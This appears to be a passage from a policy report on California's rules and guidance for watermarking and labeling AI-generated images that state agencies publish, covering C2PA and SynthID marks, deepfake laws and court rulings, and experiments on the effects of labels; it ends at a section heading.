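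Signatories must also give people a way to check for the marks, usually for free. The EU Code encourages signatories to offer a button that adds a visible label but does not require it. California law has not required one since SB 1000.

Under the EU Code, marks have to withstand ordinary processing, including compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, and printing and scanning. But the Code sets no passing score, and companies may use their own tests until recognized ones exist. An agency therefore can't tell how often a company's marks survive from the fact that it signed the Code.

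The EU Code doesn't name C2PA, but the IPTC, which maintains metadata standards for news photographs, argues that C2PA is the only technology that meets the Code's terms for signed metadata. SEAL also signs metadata, so that claim may be too strong, but C2PA has far more support from large companies.

Independent experts wrote the EU Code to help companies comply with a law, so it may not reflect industry practice. The best evidence that it does is the list of signatories. By 18 November 2026, 103 organizations had signed the part for makers of AI systems, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). Adobe, Midjourney and xAI were not on the list. Adobe's absence does not suggest hostility to marking, since it helped found an earlier provenance initiative and built Content Credentials into Photoshop. Some public bodies, including the European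 Court of Auditors and Barcelona's provincial council, have signed the part for publishers, so a government department can evidently commit to its labeling rules.

The two-layer approach was also quite new. AI systems on the EU market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which has the same title as the EU Code.

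### What the main generators do

OpenAI has added C2PA metadata to images since 2024, and in May 2026 it also began adding Google's SynthID watermark. OpenAI says images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its service for software developers now have both marks. Older ChatGPT images in an agency's files may have only the metadata, or no mark.

Google puts SynthID in images and video from its own models. Google announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that it would add C2PA metadata to images from its Nano Banana Pro model, including those made through Vertex AI, its service for organizations. The inclusion of Vertex AI matters to agencies because California's Act may not cover every business edition they buy.

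Visible labels have become less common. Gemini users have been able to turn them off since August 2026, except where the law requires them, and ChatGPT's images have none (TechRadar, *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark*, 2026). An agency that relies on either tool's default settings may well publish a picture with hidden marks and no label.

SynthID is spreading. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's partners. But one company's tool can't necessarily read another's marks, even when both use the same technology. Gemini recognizes only the watermarks that Google's AI tools add, so an employee who uploaded a ChatGPT picture to Gemini could get a misleading negative result for SynthID. Content Credentials are easier to check across companies.

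The EU Code requires signatories to address this problem by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a common way of sending queries to the right detector, build a shared checking tool, or give each file a public "signpost" that shows which detector to use. Until then, an agency should record which generator made each picture so that it knows where to check the picture.

Relatively few people seem to check images and videos for watermarks. By May 2026, Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos, and people had used Gemini's verification feature 50 million times, according to IT Brief New Zealand. That is about one check for every 2,000 marked images and videos.

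#### A survey of 50 generators

Older evidence suggests that Google's and OpenAI's practices are not typical of the whole market. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators, chosen mostly from top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store. They made at least two pictures with each, usually a neutral one of a PhD student and a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They looked for visible labels, inspected the files, ran detection software and read the companies' documentation.

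| Finding | Generators, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Any machine-readable mark | 19 |
| Metadata showing AI origin | 12 |
| C2PA metadata | 5 |
| Invisible watermark | 8 |
| Visible label on every picture | 4 |
| Visible label that users could choose or remove | 5 |

Only Gemini had both metadata and an invisible watermark, and its metadata did not use the C2PA standard. As far as the researchers could tell, then, none of the 50 had the pair of marks that the EU Code later required. They could run detectors for only two watermarking systems, so they may have missed a watermark that a company had not documented.

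The survey predates the 2026 changes at OpenAI and Google, and the EU and California rules were not yet in force, so the share of generators that mark their output has probably risen since. But companies that build an app on another company's model may still fail to pass on its marks. In the survey, eight of the ten companies that used their own models marked their output, but only 11 of the other 40 generators did, and five of those 11 marked only some pictures. If a design firm says its app "uses" a well-known model, the department should still check a finished file for a mark.

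#### What social media does to marks

Fritz writes that many image hosts and social media platforms strip metadata to save space or protect users' privacy. Rijsbosch and colleagues describe this removal as frequent and automatic. OpenAI says a picture can lose its C2PA record when someone uploads, downloads or resizes it, changes its file format or takes a screenshot of it. OpenAI considers watermarks more durable, particularly in screenshots, but not foolproof.

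Even if a platform keeps the record, users won't know about it unless the platform reads it and displays a notice. In Fritz's illustration of how the system should work, a social network verifies the signature and adds a line such as "AI-generated image (verified)" to the post. The EU Code encourages platforms that sign it to preserve metadata, and California law also gives large platforms duties. An agency still can't control what a platform does, so the safest approach is for the agency to download its own post and check which marks remain.

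### From the generator to the rest stop

Suppose the transportation department uses ChatGPT to make the picture of a wrecked car for its "Slow down in the rain" poster. The picture will probably keep some marks at each stage and lose others:

| Stage | Signed metadata | Invisible watermark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download from ChatGPT | Present | Present | None |
| Editing | Survives if the program supports C2PA | Should survive light edits | Employee adds it |
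| Export | May be lost | Should survive | Survives |
| Department's website | May be lost | Should survive | Survives |
| Social media | Often lost | Usually survives | Survives unless someone crops it |
| Printed poster | Lost | Uncertain | Survives |

The only mark existing state policy may require here is a disclosure that people can read, and only if the State Administrative Manual is read literally. The other steps below are optional good practice, unless CDT has made them policy.

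After generating the picture, the employee downloads the original file instead of taking a screenshot, which would lose the metadata. She uploads the file to OpenAI's checking tool and confirms that it has both marks. She then saves an untouched copy and enters it in the department's log.

**Editing.** She crops the picture and adds the slogan in a program that supports Content Credentials, with that feature switched on. If the program works properly, it adds a signed record of her changes. Because ChatGPT will not have added a visible label, she also adds "Image created with AI" in large, high-contrast letters, away from the edges so that a later crop is less likely to remove it.

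**Exporting.** She needs a JPEG for the web and a PDF for the printer. Some programs have a separate export setting for credentials, so she checks the new JPEG before sending it. If its metadata is missing, she can export it again from the editing file with different settings. OpenAI's tool also accepts PDFs, but it may not find marks on a picture that another program has placed inside one. If the department has its own signing certificate, she signs the exported files at this stage, because any later change would break the signature.

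**Publishing on the website.** Website software often makes smaller copies of a picture for phones, and those copies may lose the metadata. She therefore downloads the picture from the live page and checks that version. If the metadata is missing, the web team may be able to change the settings or link to the full file. She writes alternative text that mentions the AI, and she links to OpenAI's tool so residents can check the picture.

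When she posts the picture on social media, she uploads the full-size file and checks in the preview that the label is visible. If the platform has a setting for declaring AI content, she turns it on. She repeats the disclosure in the text of the post and in the alternative text, then downloads the posted picture and checks which marks remain. If the signed record is gone and only the watermark and label are left, she can link to the version on the department's website, which may still have the record.

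If the department also made a video, her checks would be more limited. OpenAI's tool accepts images, audio and PDFs but does not list video. Gemini can check videos for Google's watermark, but only clips under 90 seconds, and only about ten a day per user. It reports which parts of a clip contain the watermark, so a department that had mixed real footage with AI scenes could confirm that the AI scenes were still marked after editing.

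A printed poster cannot carry metadata. The watermark might still be detectable if someone photographed the poster and uploaded the photo to the checking tool, since printing and scanning is one of the tests in the EU Code. But the department shouldn't count on this, so the printed label has to be large enough for drivers to read from where they stand.

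## How does the rule fit with California's other deepfake laws?

California's other laws on AI images mostly bind private companies and individuals, so they seldom apply to a state agency's own pictures. The AI Transparency Act places duties on the makers of AI tools and will extend to large platforms in 2027 and camera makers in 2028, but it does not cover the people who publish images. The watermarking guidance is meant to fill that gap for state agencies. Other laws target harmful deepfakes. A federal judge has ruled against two of them, partly because one forced private speakers to carry disclaimers, an objection that does not apply when a government labels its own images.

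### Who is responsible at each stage

| Stage | Who has the duty | What they must do | Starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an AI image | Maker of the AI tool | Add a hidden disclosure and offer a free way to check it | August 2026 |
| Downloading an AI model | Website that hosts the model | Not knowingly offer models that leave out the disclosure | January 2027 |
| Taking a photograph | Camera or phone maker | Add a hidden record by default | January 2028 |
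| Publishing | State agency | Follow SB 896 and the State Administrative Manual, and consider CDT's guidance | Already in force, apart from the guidance |
| Distributing | Large online platform | Detect, display and keep provenance data | January 2027 |

The duties on hosts, platforms and camera makers come from AB 853. SB 1000 did not change those three sections, according to the text published by CalMatters, but it changed a definition that the platform section depends on. AB 2713, which Newsom signed the same day as SB 1000, rewrote the platform section.

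### Platforms from January 2027

A "large online platform" is a social media, file-sharing or mass messaging service, or a stand-alone search engine, with more than two million monthly users. A department's own website is none of these, so the Act does not stop the department's software from dropping metadata when it resizes a picture.

GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the final text. A platform must detect provenance data in the content it distributes. It must tell users if the data identify the content as made or substantially altered by GenAI, or as captured by a camera, and name the system or device. Users must be able to inspect the details. The platform may not knowingly strip the data or a digital signature, as far as technically feasible.

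AB 2713 extended AB 853's ban on stripping to cover downloads as well as uploads, so a resident who saves an agency's poster from a social network should get the record too. It also removed platforms' option to satisfy the inspection duty by offering a copy of the picture with its data attached. Platforms may instead let users download the data alone, in a format that is hard to attach to unrelated content, apparently to stop people from moving a genuine record onto a fake picture.

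The bill's ban on deleting digital watermarks applies only to large platforms, and it may not protect most invisible watermarks. The Governor of California's summary of the bill, "[p]rohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark", is therefore too broad. Under AB 853, provenance data included any data embedded in content to verify its origin. SB 1000 narrowed the definition to data in a format that complies with or works with widely adopted specifications from a standards body. C2PA metadata should qualify, but a company's own watermark, such as Google's SynthID, probably does not by itself.

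This makes the signed metadata on the transportation department's "Slow down in the rain" poster more valuable. If the metadata survives editing and export, a large platform will have to tell viewers which AI system made the picture. If the file arrives with only an invisible watermark and the department's caption, the platform may not have to add anything.

It is less clear whether the Act protects the department's name. The Act protects "system provenance data", which excludes information that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user, and the department is arguably a user. But the ban on stripping also covers digital signatures, which the Legislature defined as identifying "the user or entity" that vouches for the information. A department that wants its name to stay with a picture should therefore sign the file as well as typing its name into the metadata.

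A platform that breaks these rules faces the same daily penalties as a toolmaker. The same public lawyers can sue it, but a department can't sue because its poster lost its record.

### Cameras from January 2028

The camera rule could help agencies with their real photographs. It covers cameras, phones and voice recorders that a manufacturer first produces for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028. These devices must embed a hidden disclosure by default and give the user the option of including the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. Manufacturers have to comply only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with established standards.

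If a fire department photographs a burning hillside with a 2028 phone and posts the picture, the platform would have to show that a capture device took it. That would give residents some evidence against a rumor that the fire is fake. But someone could also photograph an AI picture on a screen, and the result would be correctly recorded as a photograph. Agencies will also keep using older cameras for years, so a missing record will not be a reason to doubt a picture.

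### Election deepfakes

Newsom signed three laws on election deepfakes in September 2024, and only AB 2355 is clearly still in effect. It requires political committees to label advertisements generated or substantially altered by AI, and the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign regulator, enforces it. State agencies may not campaign with public money, so the law should not affect their ordinary work.

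The other two laws were AB 2655 and AB 2839. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, sued over both on the day Newsom signed them. He had posted a parody advertisement for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign that used AI to imitate her voice, and Newsom had publicly denounced it. The video platform Rumble, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and X Corp. brought similar cases, which the court combined with his.

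**AB 2655** required large platforms to block some deceptive election content and label other content as fake, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled that the law conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars the state from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble, and the state agreed not to enforce it against other platforms.

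MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reinstate AB 2655. X replied that the law forces platforms "to adopt a government-imposed system for regulating certain political content." The latest filing listed on *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, is from March 2026.

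A platform might make the same argument against the provenance duties that start in January. Those duties look easier to defend, because a platform only has to pass on data that came with the file, not judge whether a political video is deceptive.

AB 2839 banned people from posting material that would look authentic to a reasonable person, showed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened, and was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered some false depictions of election officials and voting equipment. Anyone who received such material could sue for damages. Satirists could post it only with a disclaimer.

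In *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. He cited 2024 robocalls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote. But he found that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it punished damaging fakes but not flattering ones. He also found that California could have restricted speech less by limiting the ban to false statements about when and how to vote, or by relying on defamation law and fact-checking. He suggested that the state fund its own AI education campaigns.

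The disclaimer requirement also failed in court. Kohls's lawyers had complained that the required text was too large to fit on his videos, and they quote Judge Mendez's view that a disclaimer would "kill the joke". Mendez also found the law unconstitutionally vague. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the published version of the ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, summarizes the whole law as invalid, though the injunction itself protects the plaintiffs. The appeal briefs that the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes concern AB 2655, so it is unclear whether California is still defending AB 2839.

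### Sexual deepfakes

California has let people sue over sexual deepfakes since 2020. Someone depicted without consent can sue anyone who made the deepfake and intentionally shared it, or who shared it knowing the person had not consented. AB 621, signed in 2025, extended liability to some businesses that help deepfake pornography sites operate, raised the damages and let public prosecutors sue. One 2024 law made it a crime to create and distribute realistic sexual images that cause serious distress, and another required social media companies to give victims a way to report them.

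Liability under these laws depends on whether the person depicted consented, so a watermark is no defense. An employee who made such an image on a state computer could be personally liable, but the department probably would not be, because an employer is normally liable only for what employees do as part of their jobs.

### Digital replicas

A digital replica is a highly realistic computer-generated version of a real person's voice or appearance. Two 2024 laws deal with replicas of performers. AB 2602 makes some contract terms unenforceable if they let a producer replace a performer's work with a replica but don't describe the intended uses. AB 1836 lets the heirs of dead celebrities claim at least $10,000 for some unauthorized replicas.

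SB 1111, signed on 30 September 2026, covers living people more generally and has no urgency clause, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026) reproduces its text, which has a civil and a criminal part:

- The civil part adds replicas to the existing law against using someone's likeness to advertise or sell things without consent. The victim can recover $750 or her actual losses, whichever is greater, plus the profits and possibly punitive damages. A court can also order the advertiser to withdraw the advertisement within two business days.
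- The criminal part adds replicas to the crimes of false impersonation, if the person using the replica intends to impersonate someone.

The bill's author, Senator Angelique Ashby, argued that the lack of a comprehensive law on deepfake images "leaves victims with no remedy", according to the California Assembly's *SB 1111*. That is an overstatement, because victims of sexual deepfakes can already sue. SB 1111 also has gaps. Its civil part does not cover a replica that someone shares without advertising or selling anything, and its criminal part would not cover one that its maker openly presents as fake. Another 2026 bill, SB 1142, would have let people revoke their consent to a replica, but it stalled in a Senate committee in May.

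In a smaller change, SB 1111 removes a presumption that protected employers. If an employee's photograph appeared only incidentally in an employer's advertisement, the law used to presume that the employer had not knowingly used it without consent. A department that puts staff in its advertisements now has more reason to get written consent, whether or not it uses AI.

Neither part of SB 1111 should apply to the official whose English speech an AI program turns into Spanish, because she agreed to it. If a parks department used an AI copy of a famous climber to sell annual passes, it would need the climber's permission even with a clear "Created with AI" label.

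### Synthetic performers in advertisements

SB 1050, signed on 16 September 2026, covers realistic AI performers who do not resemble any identifiable person. An advertisement that prominently features one must clearly disclose it, in words similar to "no human performer is depicted", according to GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026). The requirement also covers AI voices that read the narration. The law exempts most advertisements for films, games and similar works, as well as the use of AI solely to translate a human performer's speech. It should also take effect on 1 January 2027.

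The law applies only to advertisements meant to sell goods or services. It therefore probably doesn't cover a health department's video of an AI-generated patient promoting free vaccines, but it would cover a state lottery commercial with the same patient. It is less clear whether the law covers a printed poster. The definition of "advertisement" ends with "other representation", but *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the law as covering video and audio.

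Even if the lottery omitted the disclosure, the usual lawsuit would fail. SB 1050 relies on California's false advertising and unfair competition laws, and courts have held that public bodies are not "persons" who can be sued under those laws. In *PETA v. Cal. Milk etc. Bd* (2005), an animal rights group sued a state milk board over advertisements claiming that great cheese comes from happy cows. The California Court of Appeal dismissed the case without deciding whether the claim was true. It reasoned that the legal definition of "person" lists individuals, firms and associations but no government bodies, and that such suits would interfere with the state's sovereign powers. It also cited an earlier decision that protected the State Lottery Commission.

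An advertising firm has no such protection. It could be liable if it creates the commercial and has it published, so it has its own reason to add the disclosure.

### When an agency could be liable

| Law | Main remedy | Could a state agency be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2355, political advertisements | Penalties from the campaign regulator | Not for its ordinary work |
| AB 2655, platforms | None while the state does not enforce it | No |
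| AB 2839, election content | Court orders and damages, but struck down | Very unlikely |
| Sexual deepfake laws | Damages, civil penalties and prosecution | Unlikely, though employees could be |
| AB 2602, performers' contracts | The contract term is unenforceable | It might lose the benefit of the term |
| AB 1836 and SB 1111, civil claims over replicas | Damages and profits | Possibly, through its employees |
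| SB 1111, impersonation | Prosecution | Individual employees are the likelier defendants |
| SB 1050, synthetic performers | Court orders and false advertising penalties | Probably not, though its advertising firm could be |

"Through its employees" refers to California's Government Claims Act. Under that law, a public body owes damages only if a statute provides for them, but it is generally liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs. If a press officer made the climber advertisement as part of her work, the state might have to pay damages, though not punitive damages.

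None of these laws makes an agency liable for publishing a harmless AI picture without a mark. The main safeguards for such pictures are the watermarking guidance and the State Administrative Manual.

### Why the state may label its own images

The First Amendment limits what a government can make private people say. Kohls could object to a disclaimer because the video was his speech and California was trying to change it. When a department publishes a road-safety poster, the state is the speaker. The US Supreme Court has held, for example in *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), that the free speech clause does not regulate a government's own speech. A governor who tells departments to label their pictures "Created with AI" is deciding what the state says.

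A press officer who objects to the label would have no better claim, because under *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. The state can also require a label on a video that it pays a design firm to make. It would have a weaker case for requiring the firm to label everything it makes for other clients.

Private companies can object to compelled labels, but factual commercial notices are easier to defend than disclaimers on political satire. The Legislature evidently wrote SB 1050 with this in mind, since the bill's findings call the required notice a "purely factual commercial disclosure". In a related case, xAI challenged a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. A trial court refused to block the law, and the case is now before the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's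 *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

### Would federal action against state AI laws affect the guidance?

The White House's March 2026 proposal probably wouldn't affect the rule directly, because its exception for states' own use of AI easily covers an agency's label on its own picture.

The exception for states' own use of AI applies only to the legislation that President Trump's December 2025 order asks officials to draft. The order also set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and tied some broadband funding to those laws, and the exception covers neither. Advice to state press officers would still be an odd target, because it costs AI companies nothing.

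The Constitution also gives the state some protection from Congress. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can override state law by regulating private parties, but not by giving orders to state governments. Under that ruling, a federal ban on state agencies labeling their own images would probably be unconstitutional unless it were part of a general rule for everyone who publishes AI images.

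A federal law could do more damage indirectly, by overriding the AI Transparency Act. Toolmakers would then no longer have to add hidden marks for Californians, platforms would not have to keep them, and the two sections that the guidance must follow would lose their force. Agencies could still add captions and sign their own files, but they would depend on companies to supply the other marks voluntarily or to comply with European law.

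### Earlier plans for CDT and GovOps

Legislators had already tried to involve both departments in provenance, with more ambitious plans than the Order's. In 2022 they directed the secretary of GovOps, under section 11547.5 of the Government Code, to develop a "coordinated plan" on deepfakes. The plan had to examine, among other things, whether state departments could adopt standards for identifying where digital content came from, and how creators could use cryptography to certify authentic media. These questions are close to the subject of the watermarking paragraph. It is unclear whether GovOps finished the plan before the section's expiry date.

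Two 2024 bills, neither of which passed, would have made CDT something like a regulator. AB 3050, by Assemblymember Evan Low, would have required the department to set watermark standards and barred companies from generating covered AI material that did not meet them. AB 3211, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, contained detailed rules for AI companies, platforms and camera makers, and at least one version would have let CDT write regulations and fine companies.

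Wicks brought back the platform and camera duties the next year in AB 853, which gave CDT no role and left enforcement to the attorney general and local government lawyers. She revised the platform duties in AB 2713. In March 2026, Newsom gave CDT the much smaller job of advising the state's own agencies, which needed no vote in the Legislature.

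## Do labels on government images limit misinformation?

A label on an agency's AI-generated picture can keep some people from mistaking an invented scene for a real one, although the effect in experiments is modest. It does almost nothing to stop forgers from imitating the agency, and little to stop people from dismissing a real photograph as fake. Digitally signing real photographs would help more with both problems, but paragraph 5 of the Order covers only images that are AI-generated or significantly manipulated.

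### Three different problems

An agency's own synthetic image may mislead people. In January 2026 the official White House account posted a realistic picture of civil rights attorney Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears after her arrest. The picture was an altered version of one that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's account had already posted, according to Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026). A label such as "Face altered with AI" would have identified the change for viewers.

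Impostors may also pass off fake images as an agency's own. In October 2026, people shared what looked like a screenshot of a White House post showing President Trump in a sauna with five bare-chested men. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found no such post on the White House account or in archived copies of it, and traced the picture to a satire account. Rules about how the White House marks its own images would not have prevented this. Route Fifty describes more dangerous hypothetical fakes, such as a video of a governor announcing an evacuation.

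Finally, people may dismiss a real image as fake. Psychologists call the advantage this gives dishonest people the "liar's dividend". In September 2025, a video showed someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. A White House official said it showed a contractor doing regular maintenance, but Trump told reporters it was AI-generated (Tuquero, 2025, *The AI president*). Trump added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

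A government that posts AI-manipulated images can lead people to doubt its other images. Poynter notes that a photo of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro on Truth Social, Trump's social network, was hard to believe because of earlier AI-manipulated posts. Labels could help a little, because a department that reliably labels its synthetic pictures gives people some reason to believe the unlabeled ones.

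### Signing real photographs

If an emergency office signed every photograph and video it published, a journalist who received the original file could confirm that it came from the office and had not been altered. Signatures are better for confirming real images than for exposing fakes, because even genuine files often lose their signatures online. To expose something like the sauna picture, people would still have to check the agency's account or an archive.

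A department's signature won't persuade someone who thinks the department is lying. A signature from the camera is better evidence because it shows that a device recorded the scene. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* reports that Leica shipped the first camera with C2PA signing in 2023, so agencies could buy such cameras without waiting for California's 2028 rule.

People would also have to see the evidence and believe it. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,870 British adults saw a real news article about protests in California. Some saw it with the original news agency photo and others with a closely matched AI version, each with or without a line giving the image's source. Of those who saw the real photo without a credit, 47.2% said it was AI-generated. The photographer's credit reduced this only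 to 42.9%. A signature that viewers have to look up would probably persuade even fewer people, unless platforms displayed the result prominently.

### What governments publish

Tuquero counted 36 posts using AI on Trump's Truth Social account between his inauguration and 23 October 2025, or about four a month. The White House account on X had made at least 14. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's account also posted an AI picture of Trump wearing a Nobel Peace Prize medal. The US Department of Homeland Security uses video generators from Google and Adobe for public content, according to Government Technology's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos*. These accounts are a poor guide to how often California's departments publish AI images, since a state road-safety campaign has little in common with a president's social media feed.

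Many of the federal pictures are openly fictitious, as PBS notes of one showing Trump as pope, so a label would add little to them. Realistic edits are more of a concern. In September 2026, Trump posted a photo of Chinese President Xi Jinping's arrival from which someone appears to have removed both first ladies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene*.

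In October, Trump posted before-and-after pictures of a White House column. Reddit users noticed that the steps beside the restored column did not match, and Google's detection tool identified the image as "made or edited with OpenAI", according to a summary by the news aggregator gen-ai.news, *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026). The tool probably detected a hidden mark, which would mean that the mark let outsiders check an official's picture without his cooperation.

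Public criticism has not stopped the practice. After the Levy Armstrong picture, a White House communications official wrote that the "memes will continue". Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, told Fortune that such posts erode the trust people should be able to have in government information, though this is his judgment rather than a measured effect. A Republican consultant generally praised the White House's social media work but conceded that people's grandparents might not recognize a realistic picture as a meme.

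Some misleading government videos contain no AI-generated content. A Washington Post investigation found at least six Homeland Security videos that misrepresented where and when scenes were filmed, according to Mediaite's *Trump White House Defends Misleading DHS Propaganda Because They Are ‘Banger Memes’*. Neither an AI label nor a signature would reveal that real footage is falsely described.

### Do people notice labels?

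Many people miss AI labels. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* describes an experiment on political advertisements in which as many as 37% of viewers did not recall any disclaimer about AI.

The company MediaScience tested four AI labels on video advertisements with 900 Americans, according to EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers*. TV Technology's *Study* reports that text shown for the first three seconds raised awareness of the AI by 28%, and text shown throughout raised it by 36%. An icon was the least effective label, although 42% of participants preferred it. An agency should therefore use text and keep it on screen.

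Labels that are easier to notice can reduce trust more. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes a study in which many viewers overlooked a disclaimer in small type, while larger type measurably reduced viewers' trust. This could tempt a department to choose small type.

### What labels do to belief

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, either unlabeled or with one of several labels, and later rated their belief in its claim. On average, labels reduced belief modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. A fall of 0.25 would move an average person to about the 40th percentile of belief among those who saw no label.

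The effect on belief depended on the label's wording. A plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment, while a label that also warned that the image could mislead people reduced it by 0.34 standard deviations in the second. The plain label did not significantly change people's willingness to share the post in either experiment.

All of those images were misleading, whereas a state agency's picture usually accompanies accurate advice. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge news posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Labels raised the share of correct judgments from 82.1% to 84.9% for false claims paired with AI-generated images. But participants who saw labels were less likely to believe true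 claims paired with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made ones.

Participants seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim itself was false. Overall, labels made them slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a scale where zero means guessing, people who saw labels scored 0.41 on average, compared with 0.47 for people who saw none. The difference was barely statistically significant.

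Two more studies found that labels can reduce belief in accurate information. In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels on AI images lowered belief in political news posts even when the claims were true. The Debrief reports on an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels made true science posts less credible and false ones more credible. The increased credibility of false posts conflicts with the other experiments, so the effect of labels on false claims may depend on the subject or the format.

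A driver who reads "Created with AI" on the "Slow down in the rain" poster might therefore take the advice less seriously. The transportation department could try a label that distinguishes the picture from the advice, such as "AI illustration. Safety advice from the Department of Transportation", though none of these experiments tested that wording.

#### Unlabeled images gain credit

Becker's concern that people assume unlabeled content is authentic has some experimental support. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with AI images. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of those six. The labels reduced people's belief that the pictured events had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations. Belief in the events shown in unlabeled images rose by about a fifth as much.

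That increase is small, but it could benefit a forger whose unlabeled fake appears among an agency's labeled pictures. Explaining the labeling policy may not help. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research on credibility warnings in which unlabeled items still gained credibility after participants learned how the labeling worked.

### Videos that people know are fake

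Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a video still influences people after a specific warning that it is a deepfake. In their second experiment, 275 Americans learned about a fictional local official. Most then watched a video in which he appeared to admit taking a bribe, while a control group saw a version with the confession obscured by noise. They rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty):

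| What participants saw | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, with a specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Control video | −0.29 | 10.4% |

The warning removed a little over 60% of the video's effect on the average rating. The groups were small (only 34 people received the specific warning), but two other experiments, with 175 and 223 people, had similar results. Around half of the participants who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it.

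One reason for caution is that the official and his crime were fictional. Some participants may have treated the video as a clue in a story, even though the story said it was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule this out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with 1,250 British participants. In a deepfake, a supposed witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning accounted for about 13% of the variation in how guilty people thought he was, after allowing for the other factor in the experiment, but people who received it still thought him guiltier than those who never saw the video. The replication is not fully independent, because Clark and Lewandowsky co-wrote it and it also used a fictional case.

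Both teams warned viewers before the video that it was a deepfake, which is a stronger warning than a corner label saying "AI". An agency therefore can't count on a label to undo the false impression a realistic image creates. If a fire department shows flames reaching a street that is not burning, some residents may remember the flames but forget the label. A map or an obvious drawing would be safer.

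### Do labels cost an agency trust?

None of these experiments tested a label on a government agency's own image, so the evidence is indirect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It also describes a study by Li and Lu in which AI-generated news images reduced trust in the organization compared with photographs. The study closest to a public body's work may be one by Lim and Schmälzle on AI-generated health messages, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, in which disclosing the source made people's ratings slightly but significantly worse.

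Other experiments found little or no harm. Adena and colleagues offered participants the news outlet's newsletter. Among those who saw the real photo without a credit, 36.5% signed up, compared with 37.0% to 39.3% in the other groups. People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even when it was real. But the experiment did not randomly assign those beliefs, and people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect AI.

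In the MediaScience study, labels did not significantly affect people's opinions of the advertisement or the brand. *From AI labels to trust* found that labels made AI videos seem less authentic but did not directly change trust or willingness to share.

The results for text are similarly mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a representative sample of British adults instead of volunteers from an online panel. It found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited wider effects. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and an AI label made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

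A systematic review of AI in journalism, *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, found only ten studies of disclosure, few of which isolated its effect. A label probably reduces trust in an agency, at least among some audiences, but it is unclear by how much.

### Arguments for marking official images

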